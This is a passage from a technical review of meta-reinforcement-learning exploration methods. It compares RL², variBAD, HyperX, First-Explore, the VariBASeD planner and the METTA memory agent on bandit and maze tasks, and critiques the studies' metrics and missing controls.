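| Dark Treasure Room | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the bandit, a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others average 0. Four of RL²'s five runs pulled only the safe lever and earned exactly 50. Thompson sampling earned 123.3, because it explores according to its belief and doesn't have to learn from reward whether exploring is worthwhile. RL² did well when Norman and Clune reduced the safe lever's reward to 0, so the 0.5 reward caused its failure. They also tuned variBAD and HyperX on the bandit, but left them out of the comparison because both performed poorly even when the safe lever gave 0.

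In Ray Maze, the agent sees three objects, each of which gives 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. RL² and variBAD learned to spin on the spot in every run, which earns exactly 0, while the best possible score is at most 0.64. HyperX's bonuses did not offset the expected loss from exploring. Norman and Clune point out that the ordinary reward still discourages exploration as the bonuses fade. In the Dark Treasure Room, HyperX moved more than variBAD, but mostly over cells it had already visited.

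First-Explore has no explicit belief. It switches to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes, whatever it has found, so unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, it cannot stop exploring early once it is certain. Its success shows that changing the training goal can matter more than adding a belief. The explore policy also ignores the consequences of mistakes, which Norman and Clune warn could be dangerous for a robot in a real kitchen.

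### Planning over beliefs

VariBASeD, a 2026 planner by de Vries and colleagues, uses a learned belief to look ahead. Before each action, it simulates several possible futures, called particles, from the current state and belief. In each one, it samples actions, predicts rewards and next states, and updates the belief as if the simulated events had happened. It keeps the promising futures and trains the policy to imitate the actions that led to them. Because the belief changes during the simulations, the planner can favor an action for the information it would provide.

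More planning improved the results on the grid world, where the budgets ranged from 8 particles simulated one step ahead to 32 simulated four steps ahead. Because the number and depth of the simulations increased together, either could explain the gain. On a second task, where the agent has 20 tries to find the best input to an unknown function, raising the number of particles from 8 to 32 slightly lowered performance. De Vries and colleagues suggest that fewer particles make the choices noisier and the training data more varied. If so, the agent benefited from undirected variation in training even though it had a belief to plan with.

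Agents that plan this way still need meta-exploration. Until the agent reaches a reward in training, the model has no reward to predict, so all simulated futures look equally good. The grid world is small, with six episodes of ten steps per trial, so the agent can find its first rewards by ordinary wandering. Because the study has no variBAD agent or working RL² baseline, its results cannot separate the benefit of planning from that of the belief.

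### A memory that searches a maze

METTA, which Najar and colleagues published in October 2026, has no explicit belief. Its memory gives the policy one vector, without a probability distribution over tasks or a decoder that predicts rewards. Within each episode, the memory adjusts its weights to predict one internal signal from another. These signals come from the agent's recorded experience, and outer training shapes them using reward alone. Because METTA is a memory-only agent, its success is evidence that systematic search does not require an explicit belief.

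METTA's hardest test is a 7×7 maze with the goal at least ten steps from the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and nothing before that. It has ten episodes of up to 500 steps each. Najar and colleagues trained on 100 combinations of start and goal and tested on 24 others. METTA covered more of the maze than the transformer agents ECET and TrMRL, and the areas it visited in consecutive episodes overlapped less.

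The overlap figures are harder to interpret than the coverage figures. Overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in either, excluding the starting cell. An ideal agent that finds the goal in the first episode and then repeats the shortest route has an overlap of 1 in eight of the nine pairs of episodes, so its average is at least 0.89, higher than METTA's 0.792. Low overlap is desirable only before the first success, and Najar and colleagues do not report the two phases separately. METTA chooses its actions deterministically at test, so changes in its route should come from its memory.

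Some of METTA's advantage comes from its memory. When Najar and colleagues switched off memory updates within episodes, test performance fell sharply in the maze but changed little on Meta-World's ML10 benchmark, where the agent can see the goal and mainly has to recognise the type of task. Removing the policy's direct access to the current state also lowered success in the maze, consistent with Beck and colleagues' results on the 5×5 grid.

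Najar and colleagues attribute variBAD's slower progress in the maze to sparse reward, which gives the belief little evidence until the agent succeeds. But an exact belief would still change before then, because each empty cell rules out one place for the goal. The problem is more likely in training, because the encoder can learn what an empty cell means only after some trials have reached a goal.

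The comparison also covers a short training period. Najar and colleagues measured coverage and overlap after 1.5 million steps, whereas HyperX was trained for 50 million steps on the semicircle and 400 million on sparse AntGoal. METTA learned faster than variBAD from the same amount of data, but the maze results do not show how well variBAD would perform with more. The maze experiments also did not include HyperX, which would have tested whether variBAD learned slowly because it rarely reached the goal in training. Another control would add variBAD's decoder to METTA's memory and keep everything else the same.
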